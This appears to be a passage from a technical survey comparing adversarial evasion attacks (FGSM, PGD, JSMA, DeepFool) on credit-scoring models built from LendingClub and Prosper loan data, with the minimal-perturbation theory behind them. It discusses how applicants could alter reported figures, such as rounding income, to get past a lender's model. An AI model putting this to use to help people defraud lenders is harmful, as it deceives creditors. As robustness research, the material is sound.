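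This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. The survey *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence of transfer between models as different as decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. But the size of the perturbation now depends on two models. The gradient gives the shortest way across the substitute's boundary, but the ensemble's boundary may be further away or in another direction. A large perturbation may therefore mean that the attack spread its change badly, or only that the substitute was a poor copy of the ensemble.

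## Theory: the smallest change that flips a linear classifier

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. We can calculate exactly the smallest change that flips its prediction. This change depends on the norm used to measure it, and FGSM, raw-gradient PGD and JSMA each come close to the optimum for a different norm.

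The margin m is the amount by which the attacker must raise the score to change the prediction. For the loan applicant, m is 0.405. With weights w, a perturbation δ raises the score by w·δ. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that the perturbation fools a linear classifier if and only if w·δ exceeds m. If w·δ equals m, the record lies on the boundary and the score needs a slight further increase, which the formulas below leave out.

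### The optimum for each norm

Changing feature i by δᵢ raises the score by at most |wᵢ| × |δᵢ|, and by that much only if δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. The smallest change that flips the classifier then depends on the norm used to measure it.

The L∞ norm of a change, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest amount by which any feature moves. The change can raise the score by at most ‖δ‖∞‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Raising the score by m therefore requires ‖δ‖∞ to be at least m/‖w‖₁. An attacker achieves this minimum by moving every feature by exactly that amount in the direction that raises the score, because if one feature moved less, another would have to move more.

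The L1 norm measures the total change across all features. A unit of change raises the score most in the feature with the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞, so a change δ raises the score by at most ‖δ‖₁‖w‖∞. The smallest L1 change that flips the classifier is therefore m/‖w‖∞, and the attacker achieves it by changing that feature alone.

Under L2, the score rises by ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the perturbation. The cosine is at most 1, so raising the score by m takes a perturbation of size at least m/‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this minimum by moving every feature in proportion to its weight, which makes the angle zero.

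| Measure of size | Smallest successful change | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | m/‖w‖₁ | Sign step: every feature moves by m/‖w‖₁ |
| L2 | m/‖w‖₂ | Gradient step: feature i moves by m × wᵢ/‖w‖₂² |
| L1 | m/‖w‖∞ | Single-feature step: the feature with the largest weight moves by m/‖w‖∞ |

The norm in each denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest effect on the score that a change of size 1 can have. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use the L2 formula to build an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They extend it to other norms with Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the three arguments above.

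If features can move without limit, the smallest L0 change is always 1, because changing any one feature with a non-zero weight is enough to flip the classifier. L0 therefore has no useful formula of this kind.

### Three ways across the same boundary

Suppose the margin is 2 and the weights are (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Then ‖w‖₁ = 6, ‖w‖₂ = √17.5 = 4.18 and ‖w‖∞ = 4. The sign step moves every feature by 2/6 = 0.333. The gradient step multiplies the weights by 2/17.5, which gives (0.457, 0.114, 0.057, 0.057). The single-feature step moves the first feature by 2/4 = 0.5. Each step raises the score by 2. The percentages in the table assume that every feature starts at 1.

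| Measure | Sign step | Gradient step | Single-feature step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | 1.333 | 0.686 | 0.500 |
| L2 | 0.667 | 0.478 | 0.500 |
| L∞ | 0.333 | 0.457 | 0.500 |
| Average percentage change, all four features | 33.3% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Average percentage change, changed features only | 33.3% | 17.1% | 50.0% |

The sign step is the smallest change in L∞ and the largest in L1 and L2. The single-feature step is the smallest in L0 and L1 and the largest in L∞. It is only 5% longer than the optimum in L2, because the first feature has most of the weight.

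The two averages again differ for the single-feature step, and an attacker can manipulate the one that counts only changed features. Changing each of the other three features by a negligible amount lowers that average from 50% to about 12.5%, even though the total change grows slightly.

### Which attack takes which step

These three steps are also the fastest ways to raise the score from a given record. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) derives all three from one lemma about training algorithms. If each step is limited to a fixed size, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient under L∞, the gradient divided by its length under L2, and the largest entry of the gradient under L1. An attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the record's features instead of the training gradient. On a two-class linear model, this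 gradient is proportional to the weights.

FGSM takes the sign step, so searching for the smallest ε that flips the prediction gives the exact minimum L∞ change for this model. In the example, the search would end at an ε just above 0.333.

Raw-gradient PGD moves in the direction of the gradient step until a feature reaches the limit on its change. If the limit is above 0.457, and the attack takes small steps and stops at the decision boundary, it comes very close to the L2 optimum. With a limit of 0.4, the first feature stops there and the others continue in proportion to their weights. The resulting change is (0.4, 0.267, 0.133, 0.133), with an L2 length of 0.516, which is still the shortest L2 change that respects the limit. At a limit of 0.333, every feature has to move by the full limit, so the result is the sign step.

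JSMA takes the single-feature step if it uses the single-feature map, can move the feature in the helpful direction and has a small enough θ. Its usual version moves features in pairs. In the example, it would move the first two features by 0.4 each, for an L1 of 0.8 and an L2 of 0.566. With θ = 1, the single-feature version would move the first feature by 1, twice as far as necessary. This doubles the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes but leaves the L0 at 1.

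*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) breaks attacks down into interchangeable parts and assigns the largest-entry step to L0 instead of L1. The two norms give the same step when every feature can move the same distance, but can give different steps when some features have less room to move than others.

### How much an even change wastes

Suppose the example also has twelve features with a weight of 0.01 each. The sum of the weights rises only from 6 to 6.12, so the sign step moves each feature by about 0.327, only slightly less than before. But it moves sixteen features instead of four, so its L2 length nearly doubles, from 0.667 to 1.307, and its L1 size rises from 1.333 to 5.229. The twelve new features account for three quarters of the L1 size but only 2% of the increase in the score.

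The gradient step moves each new feature by about 0.001, and its L2 length stays at 0.478. The single-feature step does not change. Adding nearly irrelevant columns therefore makes FGSM look much worse under L1 and L2, even though the smallest change that crosses the boundary stays practically the same.

A ratio expresses this waste. The sign step moves n features by m/‖w‖₁, so its L2 length is √n × m/‖w‖₁. Dividing by the optimum, m/‖w‖₂, gives

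waste ratio = √n × ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

The margin cancels out, so for a given linear model the waste ratio is the same for every record. It is 1.39 with four features and 2.73 with sixteen. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) uses a closely related quantity, the density of a gradient, to compare training algorithms. The density is 1 divided by the square of the waste ratio, and lies between 1/n and 1.

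The waste ratio therefore lies between 1 and √n. It approaches √n when one weight dominates and the others are tiny but not zero. If the others are exactly zero, FGSM does not move those features, and the change is as short as possible. (Under L∞ alone, features with zero weight may move or stay put, because neither affects the largest change.)

Having many features does not by itself make the ratio large. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio is close to √(π/2), about 1.25, whether there are a hundred features or a million. FGSM makes a much larger change than necessary only when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

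Under L1, the corresponding ratio is n × ‖w‖∞/‖w‖₁, or the largest absolute weight divided by the average absolute weight. It is 2.7 with four features and 10.5 with sixteen, so an even change exceeds the smallest sufficient change by a larger factor under L1 than under L2.

#### When an even change is not wasteful

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the waste ratio is 1, and the sign step and the gradient step are identical. The L1 ratio is also 1, because a unit of movement raises the score by the same amount however the attacker divides it among the features. FGSM's step is then optimal under L1, L2 and L∞, and is suboptimal only in the number of features it changes.

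With unequal weights, the sign step is the best choice only if the size of an attack is measured by its largest single change. Suppose a lender checks each figure on an application against an outside estimate and flags any that is more than a third of a standard deviation off. The attacker can then change extra features without being flagged, so it makes sense to move every feature up to that limit. If the attacker has to forge a separate document for each altered figure, the same plan requires four forgeries instead of one.

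A change concentrated in one feature can, in turn, be larger than necessary under L∞. Its L∞ size is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖∞ times the optimum. This ratio is only 1.5 in the four-feature example, but it would be 784 for a model that gave equal weight to all the pixels of a handwritten digit. Concentrating the change therefore adds little to its L∞ size in a table where a few features dominate, but a great deal in an image where thousands of pixels matter about equally.

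#### Scaling and training change the ratio

The weights depend on the units of the features, so the waste ratio does too. For the invented loan model, whose features are measured in standard deviations, the ratio is 1.17. The smallest sign step that flips its decision moves each feature by 0.239 standard deviations, which raises income by about $14,700, lowers the debt ratio by 4.3 percentage points and cuts the loan request by about $1,990.

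Switching the same model to min-max units multiplies each weight by the number of standard deviations in the feature's range, which is about 555 for the debt ratio in the uncleaned LendingClub data and 4.7 for the loan amount. The waste ratio rises to 1.71. The smallest successful sign step now raises income by about $6,700, lowers the debt ratio by 7.7 points and cuts the loan by $30.

Training can also change how even the weights are. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training a logistic regression on FGSM examples adds a penalty of ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss, similar to L1 regularisation, which pushes small weights towards zero. The penalty fades once the model classifies an example confidently enough. A model trained this way probably relies on fewer features, so any small weights that remain would make FGSM's change even less efficient in L2, although the model resists it better in L∞.

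### FGSM and sign-PGD reach the same point

With enough steps, sign-PGD reaches the same point as FGSM on a two-class linear model, as it did for the loan applicant. From the original record, k steps of size α are enough if kα ≥ ε. From a random start, a feature may begin at the wrong end of its allowed interval, so guaranteeing the same result requires kα ≥ 2ε.

With too few steps, PGD does worse than FGSM. At ε = 0.35 in the four-feature example, FGSM raises the score by 2.1 and succeeds. Twenty PGD steps of 0.01 from the original record move each feature by only 0.2 and raise the score by 1.2, so the attack fails.

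Limits on the features' ranges do not make FGSM and sign-PGD differ either. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping a record to the L∞ budget and to the valid range, in either order, gives the closest permitted point. Given enough steps, any difference between the two attacks on a logistic regression must therefore come from settings such as early stopping. In experiments on loan applications, the two attacks do agree on such models.

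This no longer holds with three or more classes. The loss gradient then combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, which shift as the attack changes the record. The gradient's sign for a feature can therefore flip during the attack, even though every class score is linear.

With several classes, the attacker also has to calculate the distance to each wrong class, using the difference between its weights and those of the current class. Which class is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose the score for a borrower's current grade is 1 point above the scores for grades B and C, and the weight differences are (2, 0) for B and (1.2, 1.2) for C. C is nearer under L∞ (1/2.4 = 0.42, against 1/2 = 0.5 for B), but B is nearer under L1 (1/2 = 0.5, against 1/1.2 = 0.83 for C).

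### Features at the edge of their range

A borrower with a debt ratio of 3% can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations, however salient that feature is. Such limits change the optimum. In the earlier example with four features and weights (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5), if the first feature can rise by only 0.3, it adds at most 1.2 to the score, and the other three must supply the remaining 0.8.

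| Best change under | Change to each feature | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.500 | 0.755 | 0.400 |
| L2 | (0.3, 0.533, 0.267, 0.267) | 1.367 | 0.719 | 0.533 |
| L1 | (0.3, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.100 | 0.854 | 0.800 |

FGSM with clipping produces the change in the first row at ε = 0.4, so it is still optimal under L∞. Its excess L2 size has fallen from 39% to 5% because the attacker can no longer exploit the most salient feature. An even change therefore looks better on records whose important features are already near their limits.

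The best L1 change now needs two features instead of one. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the general rule: take the features in order of weight and move each one to its limit until the budget runs out. For an L1 budget of 12, a common choice for small colour photographs, they calculate that the best step changes more than 24 values on average if the pixel values are random. They also found that earlier L1 versions of PGD ignored the pixel limits when projecting and clipped afterwards, which kept the attack out of part of the allowed region.

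This shortcut is exact under L∞ but generally not under L2. DeepFool also computes its step without the limits and then clips it. In the example, its first step would be the original gradient step with the first feature cut back to 0.3. That raises the score by only 1.37, so the attack needs further steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) avoids this by calculating the nearest point on the boundary that respects every limit, which takes little more computation than sorting the features. A comparison that uses exact clipping for FGSM and approximate clipping for L1 or L2 attacks is therefore biased towards FGSM.

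### Curved boundaries

For a neural network, the same formulas give only an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes between the input and the decision boundary.

Suppose the score must rise by 1 and two features can change. Raising the first by δ₁ adds 4δ₁ − 8δ₁², which peaks at 0.5 when δ₁ is 0.25 and then falls. Raising the second by δ₂ adds δ₂. Many real features behave like the first, such as credit utilisation, which scores best at a moderate level. The gradient at the original record is (4, 1), so the linear formula predicts that raising both features by 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 is enough.

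FGSM fails at every ε because it moves both features by ε, which adds 5ε − 8ε², at most about 0.78. Sign-PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it keeps the first feature near 0.25 while the second continues to rise. With small steps, it succeeds at an ε just above 0.5, the true L∞ minimum. JSMA also recomputes the gradient. With the single-feature map and θ = 0.1, it raises the first feature twice and then switches to the second, ending at (0.2, 0.6).

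FGSM can also fail at large ε in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, it could not make the classifier mislabel every image, even with a very large ε. When FGSM fails this way on a record, a search over ε finds no successful change, although a modest one exists.

DeepFool handles curved boundaries by applying the linear formula repeatedly. It steps to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradient there and steps again until the prediction changes. On image networks it found much smaller changes than FGSM, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is greedy and may not find the smallest. Each step moves towards the boundary nearest the current point, which may not be the one nearest the original record. Croce and Hein's 2019 attack, FAB, corrects for this by pulling each step towards the original record and moving back towards it each time the prediction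 changes.

Finding the exact smallest change is much harder for a neural network. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one could solve the linear problem inside every piece and keep the smallest answer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes this as efficient within a single piece but infeasible overall, because there are far too many pieces.

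Curvature also affects how quickly an attack raises the loss. Balles and colleagues found that, in training, sign steps make faster progress than gradient steps when the gradient is spread evenly over the features and the strongest curvature lies along individual features. Gradient steps did much better on test functions whose curvature was mild and ran diagonally across features. These results concern the number of steps, not the size of the final change, but they matter when an attack has a fixed number of steps to reach the boundary.

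### Overconfident models

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a million changes none of its predictions. In a linear model, the margin m and the weights w grow by the same factor, so the size of the smallest successful change, m/‖w‖, stays the same whichever norm is used.

FGSM and PGD can nonetheless stop working, because the computer may round the gradient of the loss to zero when the model is this confident. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this on a network for small colour photographs, attacked at ε = 8/255:

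| Attack | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| Sign-PGD on the original network | 90.2% |
| Sign-PGD after dividing the logits by a million, steps of ε/10 | 12.9% |
| Sign-PGD after dividing the logits by a million, steps of ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB on the original network | 0.3% |

FAB uses the difference between two logits, which does not vanish in this way. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports the same problem on another network, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero until the logits were scaled down.

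The original JSMA also uses logits, so on an overconfident tabular model it may find small changes where FGSM and PGD find none. This difference would not be evidence about whether an even or a concentrated change is more efficient. Dividing the logits by a constant before running the attacks is an easy way to check whether overconfidence is the cause.

### The limits of JSMA's greedy choice

JSMA greedily changes whichever feature or pair looks best at the current record. On a linear model without range limits, the single-feature version is optimal apart from the size of its steps. Range limits can make it change too many features. Suppose the score must rise by 0.3. One feature has weight 2 but can rise by only 0.1, and another has weight 1 and can rise by 0.5. JSMA raises the first feature to its limit, which adds 0.2, and then has to change the second as well, although changing the second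 alone would have been enough. To alter as few features as possible, an attacker should rank them by weight multiplied by the available room, not by weight alone. JSMA's change has the smaller L1 size, 0.2 against 0.3, so even on a linear model, the change with the smallest L1 size may not alter the fewest features.

JSMA can also change more features than necessary when features interact. Suppose that features A and B each add 0.1 to the score when changed alone but 1.2 when changed together, that C, D and E add 0.4 each, and that the attacker needs to raise the score by 1. Changing A and B is enough. The single-feature version of JSMA changes C, D and E, because their individual effects are larger. The pair version also misses A and B, because it adds their separate derivatives and ignores the interaction. It changes C and D, then E and one other feature, four in total.

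The saliency map can also make JSMA change more features than necessary. Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of existing ones and ran them on handwritten digits. To push accuracy below 1%, a slightly modified JSMA had to change 17% of the pixels, while the best attack under L0 changed 10%. Replacing JSMA's map with the plain gradient, or with one based on DeepFool's formula, almost always reduced the number of pixels needed. Random starts increased it, because they alter nearly every feature before the attack selects any.

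## Direct comparisons on loan applications

Changing every feature by the same amount is wasteful when a few features carry most of a model's weight. Lenders rarely publish their models' weights, so the evidence comes from models that researchers train on public loan data. Sarkar and colleagues ran FGSM, JSMA and PGD on one such model and found FGSM the least efficient. Niewzwaag and colleagues later ran FGSM and PGD on several others and got almost the same result from both in most tests. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sarkar and colleagues used the raw gradient in PGD, while Niewzwaag and colleagues used only its sign. The later study didn't test JSMA, so it can't confirm or refute JSMA's place in the ranking.

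### Three attacks on LendingClub's grades

LendingClub gives each loan a grade from A to G, and the interest rate depends on the grade. When Sarkar and colleagues wrote, rates were 5% to 8% for an A and 25% to 29% for a G. Moving to a neighbouring grade changed the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, so an applicant with a C had good reason to want a B.

LendingClub's own model is private, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it, using 421,095 applications from 2015. The network takes 44 continuous features and 6 discrete ones, such as the applicant's state. It has two layers, of 100 and 60 units, and outputs a probability for each of the seven grades. Its grade matched LendingClub's on 94.46% of the test applications.

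The attacks changed only the 44 continuous features, which the researchers had standardised. PGD took raw-gradient steps, and JSMA used the single-feature saliency map. For each attack, the researchers varied the size of the change and counted how many correctly graded applications then received a wrong grade. They took these applications from the training data, and the network may be easier or harder to fool on applications it has never seen.

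The study's headline figure, 95% of applications misclassified at an average change of 1.3% per feature, comes from a chart whose caption does not name the attack. If the attack was FGSM, the changes were tiny. For the median LendingClub applicant, moving income, debt ratio, credit utilisation and loan amount by 0.016 standard deviations each changes them by about 1.3% on average, or roughly $1,000 of income, $140 of the loan, 0.3 points of the debt ratio and 0.4 points of credit utilisation. Such small changes might be enough because they add up over 44 features, and because a model with seven grades has more boundaries that an application could be close to than a model that only accepts or refuses.

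Sarkar and colleagues conclude from a separate chart comparing the attacks that FGSM used its perturbation less efficiently than the other methods, and that JSMA found the features that most affected the predicted grade. They write that PGD's higher efficiency "likely" came from disturbing low-salience features less. They give the comparison only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

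### Does sparing the less salient features explain PGD's result?

The explanation agrees with the theory for the version of PGD that Sarkar and colleagues used. On a linear model, a step along the raw gradient changes each feature less on average than FGSM's step does. The average change is smaller by a factor equal to the square of the waste ratio, and this factor is almost two when the weights are 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The gap could be much wider for a network with 44 features of very unequal salience.

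They did not test the explanation, however, and some of PGD's advantage could come from recomputing the gradient at each step, which helps on any curved model. They could have run PGD twice on the same network, once with the raw gradient and once with its sign, and stopped both runs as soon as the grade changed. If the proportional steps were responsible, the sign version would lose most of its advantage over FGSM. They could also have reported how far each feature moved and compared that with its gradient.

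The paper also doesn't report the number of steps, which matters because raw-gradient PGD ends up with the same perturbation as FGSM if it runs long enough under a tight limit. The observed efficiency suggests that the runs ended before this happened, but the published settings are not enough to confirm it.

None of this applies to sign-PGD, the version of PGD in most libraries and later studies, because its steps ignore how salient each feature is. In an experiment by He and colleagues on German credit records, FGSM changed an average of 4.42 features per record against a neural network, and PGD changed 4.33. These averages don't show how far each feature moved, but they give no sign that PGD left the less important ones alone.

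### Changing one ratio without a gradient

Sarkar and colleagues also designed the Max Salience Attack (MSA) to imitate an applicant who cannot compute a gradient. They raised and lowered each feature in turn by a set percentage and recorded which one caused the most misclassifications. The 1-MSA version changes only that feature, by a fixed percentage, in every application, while 2-MSA changes the two most influential features.

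Testing 44 features in both directions takes 88 trials over the whole set of applications. The trials don't require gradients, but each one requires the model's predictions for thousands of people, so a single applicant could not run the search. Any applicant could still use the result, because the chosen feature is the same for everyone. JSMA needs the gradient to choose features separately for each record.

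The most effective feature to change was the loan-to-income ratio. The researchers report that changing it alone worked "quite well", although the lack of gradients put the attack at a clear disadvantage, and that changing a second feature improved the results considerably. They point out that applicants could alter the ratio by rounding. Someone who earns $64,000 and asks for $12,000 has a ratio of 0.1875. Reporting an income of $65,000 lowers it by 1.5%, to 0.1846.

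This is probably the study's best evidence that FGSM wastes much of its change on loan data. If changing one feature, chosen once for all applicants, can change many grades, then the network's salience must be concentrated in a few features. Changing every feature equally, as FGSM does, is then inefficient, at least in L1 and L2. This argument does not depend on the PGD implementation or on how well JSMA chose its features.

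The record that MSA produces may still be impossible. A false income of $65,000 would also lower the applicant's debt-to-income ratio by 1.5%, and the network uses that ratio too. MSA changes the loan-to-income ratio but leaves the debt-to-income ratio as it was. Links of this kind between features can rule out nearly every successful attack. On LendingClub data, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.7 valid changed predictions from an attack that ignored the data's rules, compared with 2,832.3 from one that enforced them at every step and changed only what a borrower can change.

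Sarkar and colleagues name only three of the network's 44 features: the FICO credit score, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-income ratio. The network may also have used the interest rate, which is in LendingClub's public records and follows from the grade. If it did, the grade would have been easy to predict, and the attacks that concentrate their change would have had one dominant feature to target. The MSA result is some evidence that it did not, since a search through all the features would probably have picked the interest rate.

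### How the average affects the ranking

One of the study's charts gives the average change "per feature", and the other gives it "in the perturbed features". These two averages would be almost the same for FGSM and raw-gradient PGD, which change nearly every feature, but for JSMA and MSA the choice of average can reverse the result.

In an invented loan model, the smallest successful FGSM step changes the applicant's four features by 18.9% on average, and the smallest successful step along the gradient changes them by 15.7%. An ideal JSMA would change only the debt ratio, by 54%. This is the smallest of the three changes when averaged over all four features (13.5%), but by far the largest when averaged over only the features each method changes.

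JSMA's advantage over FGSM depends on which average the researchers used, but PGD's does not. On a linear two-class model, JSMA should not beat FGSM if we average over the changed features and measure in standard deviations. This is because FGSM's step has the smallest L∞ size that can change the prediction, so an attack that moves fewer features by equal amounts has to move each of them at least as far.

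Several explanations could reconcile this with the paper's ranking. The chart may average over all 44 features, contrary to its caption. JSMA may gain from recomputing its derivatives as the record changes, because the network is nonlinear and has seven classes. Or the difference may come from using percentages, which make FGSM look worse for a reason unrelated to salience.

An attack can look inefficient in percentages and efficient in standard deviations, even on the same records. For example, Niewzwaag and colleagues report a median of $11,181 and a standard deviation of $20,592 for the revolving balance in their LendingClub data, which is the amount an applicant owes on credit cards and similar accounts. At ε = 0.01, FGSM changes this balance by $206, which is 1.8% for the median applicant but 41% for someone who owes only $500. FGSM changes every feature, including those with small values,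 and a few of these can dominate its average percentage change. JSMA changes them only if they are salient.

A table with the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of the successful changes, all in standard deviations, would have removed the ambiguity. The study supports the claim that FGSM is less efficient than raw-gradient PGD on this network when size is measured as average percentage change. Its support for JSMA is weaker, because we don't know which average the curve shows.

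### Any wrong grade counts as a success

The success rate in Sarkar and colleagues' comparison counts any wrong grade as a success, even though an applicant would want a better one. In their example, the network moved three applications from grade A to grade B after their features changed by up to 4%, which would raise the borrowers' interest rates.

FGSM and PGD, as the paper defines them, increase the loss for the correct grade, which can move an application toward a better or worse grade. JSMA needs a target grade, which the paper does not state. If the target was the easiest wrong grade to reach, JSMA could also move an application in either direction. If the target was always an A, JSMA had a harder task for most applicants, and its efficiency is more impressive than the curve suggests.

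JSMA is also limited by its formula, which only increases features, so it can raise the FICO score but cannot lower the debt ratio. It would still have had plenty of features to choose from. Wiyatno and Xu describe the single-feature map as too strict, but this holds for logits, and the network here outputs probabilities.

### FGSM and sign-PGD with every feature open to attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues predicted whether borrowers would repay, a two-class task. They started from 396,030 LendingClub loans, used min-max scaling, and ran PGD for 40 sign steps of 0.01. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means a random one, and anything below 0.5 means the model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repaid more often than not.

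To choose a budget, they first let the attacks change every feature:

| Budget ε (share of each feature's range) | AUC under FGSM | AUC under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The two attacks are equal at the smallest budget but differ widely at ε = 0.2, as one would expect from a curved model, which is nearly linear over short distances. The paper does not name the model behind these figures, but the gap practically rules out the logistic regression, on which FGSM and sign-PGD reach the same point.

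Because the table covers several budgets, it can also be used to estimate roughly how large a change each attack needs. FGSM needs ε = 0.2 to lower the AUC to 0.57. By linear interpolation, PGD needs about 0.145, an L∞ change a little over a quarter smaller. To reach an AUC of 0.78, FGSM needs 0.1 and PGD about 0.08. These are estimates from five widely spaced budgets, and they measure the drop in AUC, not the misclassification rate. Still, they show that PGD needs a smaller change than FGSM on loan data because it corrects its direction as it goes, not because of salience.

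PGD and FGSM look roughly equal when compared by accuracy alone. At ε = 0.2, PGD lowers accuracy by only two points more than FGSM, but it lowers the AUC by 21 points more. Accuracy changes only when a borrower's score crosses the threshold between approval and refusal, whereas the AUC can also change when a score moves without crossing it.

Many of the changed records in this test could not exist, because the attacks could alter one-hot columns and facts about a borrower's credit history. Niewzwaag and colleagues used the test only to choose a budget for the rest of the study, which they set at ε = 0.1.

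### Four features that the applicant controls

In the main experiments, FGSM and PGD could change only annual income, the debt ratio, the revolving balance and credit utilisation. The researchers also attacked only borrowers who defaulted, and pushed the predictions for them towards "fully paid", as a dishonest applicant would want. They repeated everything on loans from Prosper, another American online lender. The AUC at ε = 0.1 was as follows.

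| Data | Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| LendingClub | Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| LendingClub | Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Prosper | Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Prosper | Neural network | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.587 |
| Prosper | Transformer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.643 |

The logistic regressions give identical results under FGSM and PGD, as the theory of linear models predicts. The other models' results barely differed between the two attacks, though theory doesn't require them to match. In each test fold of about 62,600 LendingClub loans, FGSM reduced the number of defaults predicted by the neural network from 18,325 to 17,394. PGD, which took 40 steps instead of one, reduced it to 17,387, seven fewer than FGSM.

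The near-tie probably occurred because the attacks could change so little of the record. Changing four features by 0.1 each moves a record an L2 distance of 0.2, whereas changing all the features in a 64-column table by the same amount would move it 0.8. The gradient is less likely to change sign over the shorter distance, so recomputing it helps little. Restricting an attack to a few features can therefore remove the advantage of repeated steps, even on a curved model.

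The restriction also limits the damage. The share of defaulters that the logistic regression caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, so about 14% of those it would have caught got through. The loss was larger on Prosper, where the neural network's AUC fell by 0.11, compared with 0.03 on LendingClub. The models' AUC on Prosper was about 0.70 before any attack, which shows that they had less information to work with, so the four features open to change may have mattered more. The Prosper test folds held only about 3,900 loans, and the AUC under attack varied between folds by up to 0.03, but this is too little to explain the difference.

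*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) also reports a near-tie, for a neural network tested on credit-default records. The budget was 0.05 standard deviations, and PGD took ten sign steps of 0.01. AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658 under both attacks, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 75.6% under FGSM and 74.3% under PGD. The attacks differed more clearly in calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual default rates, which rose from 0.045 to 0.065 under FGSM and 0.081 under PGD. PGD's extra steps seem to have mostly distorted the probabilities and only occasionally moved another borrower across the threshold. This result adds only modest support because it comes from one network and one dataset that the paper does not identify.

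Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested DeepFool, and its results show why a drop in AUC is a poor substitute for a count of successful attacks. The LendingClub logistic regression caught 56.2% of defaulters under DeepFool and 65.0% under FGSM, yet its AUC was higher under DeepFool, at 0.870 against 0.862. DeepFool is designed to stop just past the threshold, which leaves its defaulters near the bottom of the approved borrowers. FGSM changes every application by the full amount allowed, which pushes some defaulters much further up the ranking than they need to go for approval. The extra movement lowers the AUC further but does not help them get a loan.

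DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbations, and the paper does not report how large they were. We therefore can't tell whether it got more defaulters past the classifier because it chose its perturbations better or because they were larger.

### Models can learn to recognise an even change

Both studies also trained models on altered records to make the models more resistant to attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training records with attacked ones. Training on FGSM raised the logistic regression's AUC under FGSM to 0.947, above the 0.904 it had achieved without any attack, so the attack had apparently made defaulters easier to identify. The transformer's AUC reached 0.980.

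The researchers attribute this to the fixed size of the change. FGSM moves each of the four open features by exactly 0.1, and only for defaulters, so a model that has seen enough examples can learn to treat the shift as a sign of default. DeepFool's changes vary from borrower to borrower and end close to the decision boundary. Models trained on them had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.91 under DeepFool, about the same as on unaltered records.

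Even the smallest possible change in L∞ can be conspicuous if the attacker applies it to many applicants. A lender could learn the pattern only with examples of the attack, and only if honest applicants didn't show the same pattern. If good borrowers in a real population also exaggerated their incomes, the model would have a weaker signal.

Training on FGSM examples protected the models about as well against PGD as against FGSM. The logistic regression's AUC was 0.947 under either attack, and the neural network's was 0.952 under FGSM and 0.954 under PGD. This is further evidence that FGSM and sign-PGD make nearly the same changes when they can alter only a few features.

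Sarkar and colleagues, whose attacks spread their changes in different ways, found that protection against one attack transferred much less to others. A network trained against one of their five attacks (FGSM, raw-gradient PGD, JSMA and the two versions of MSA) remained vulnerable to another. They therefore used a training procedure that repeatedly gives more weight to whichever attack currently does the most damage, which raised accuracy under the worst attack from 50% to 70%.

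## Controlled experiments on intrusion and malware detectors

The loan studies do not establish how JSMA compares with the other attacks, because Sarkar and colleagues did not report the size of its changes in L0, L1, L2 or L∞. Network security research provides better evidence. An intrusion detector reads a record of a network connection, with features such as duration, protocol and number of bytes sent, and labels the traffic as normal or hostile. Researchers have run JSMA and FGSM on the same intrusion records since 2017, but often counted the changed features without reporting how much each one changed. More recent experiments vary an attack's settings or components, which helps to explain why the attacks differ.

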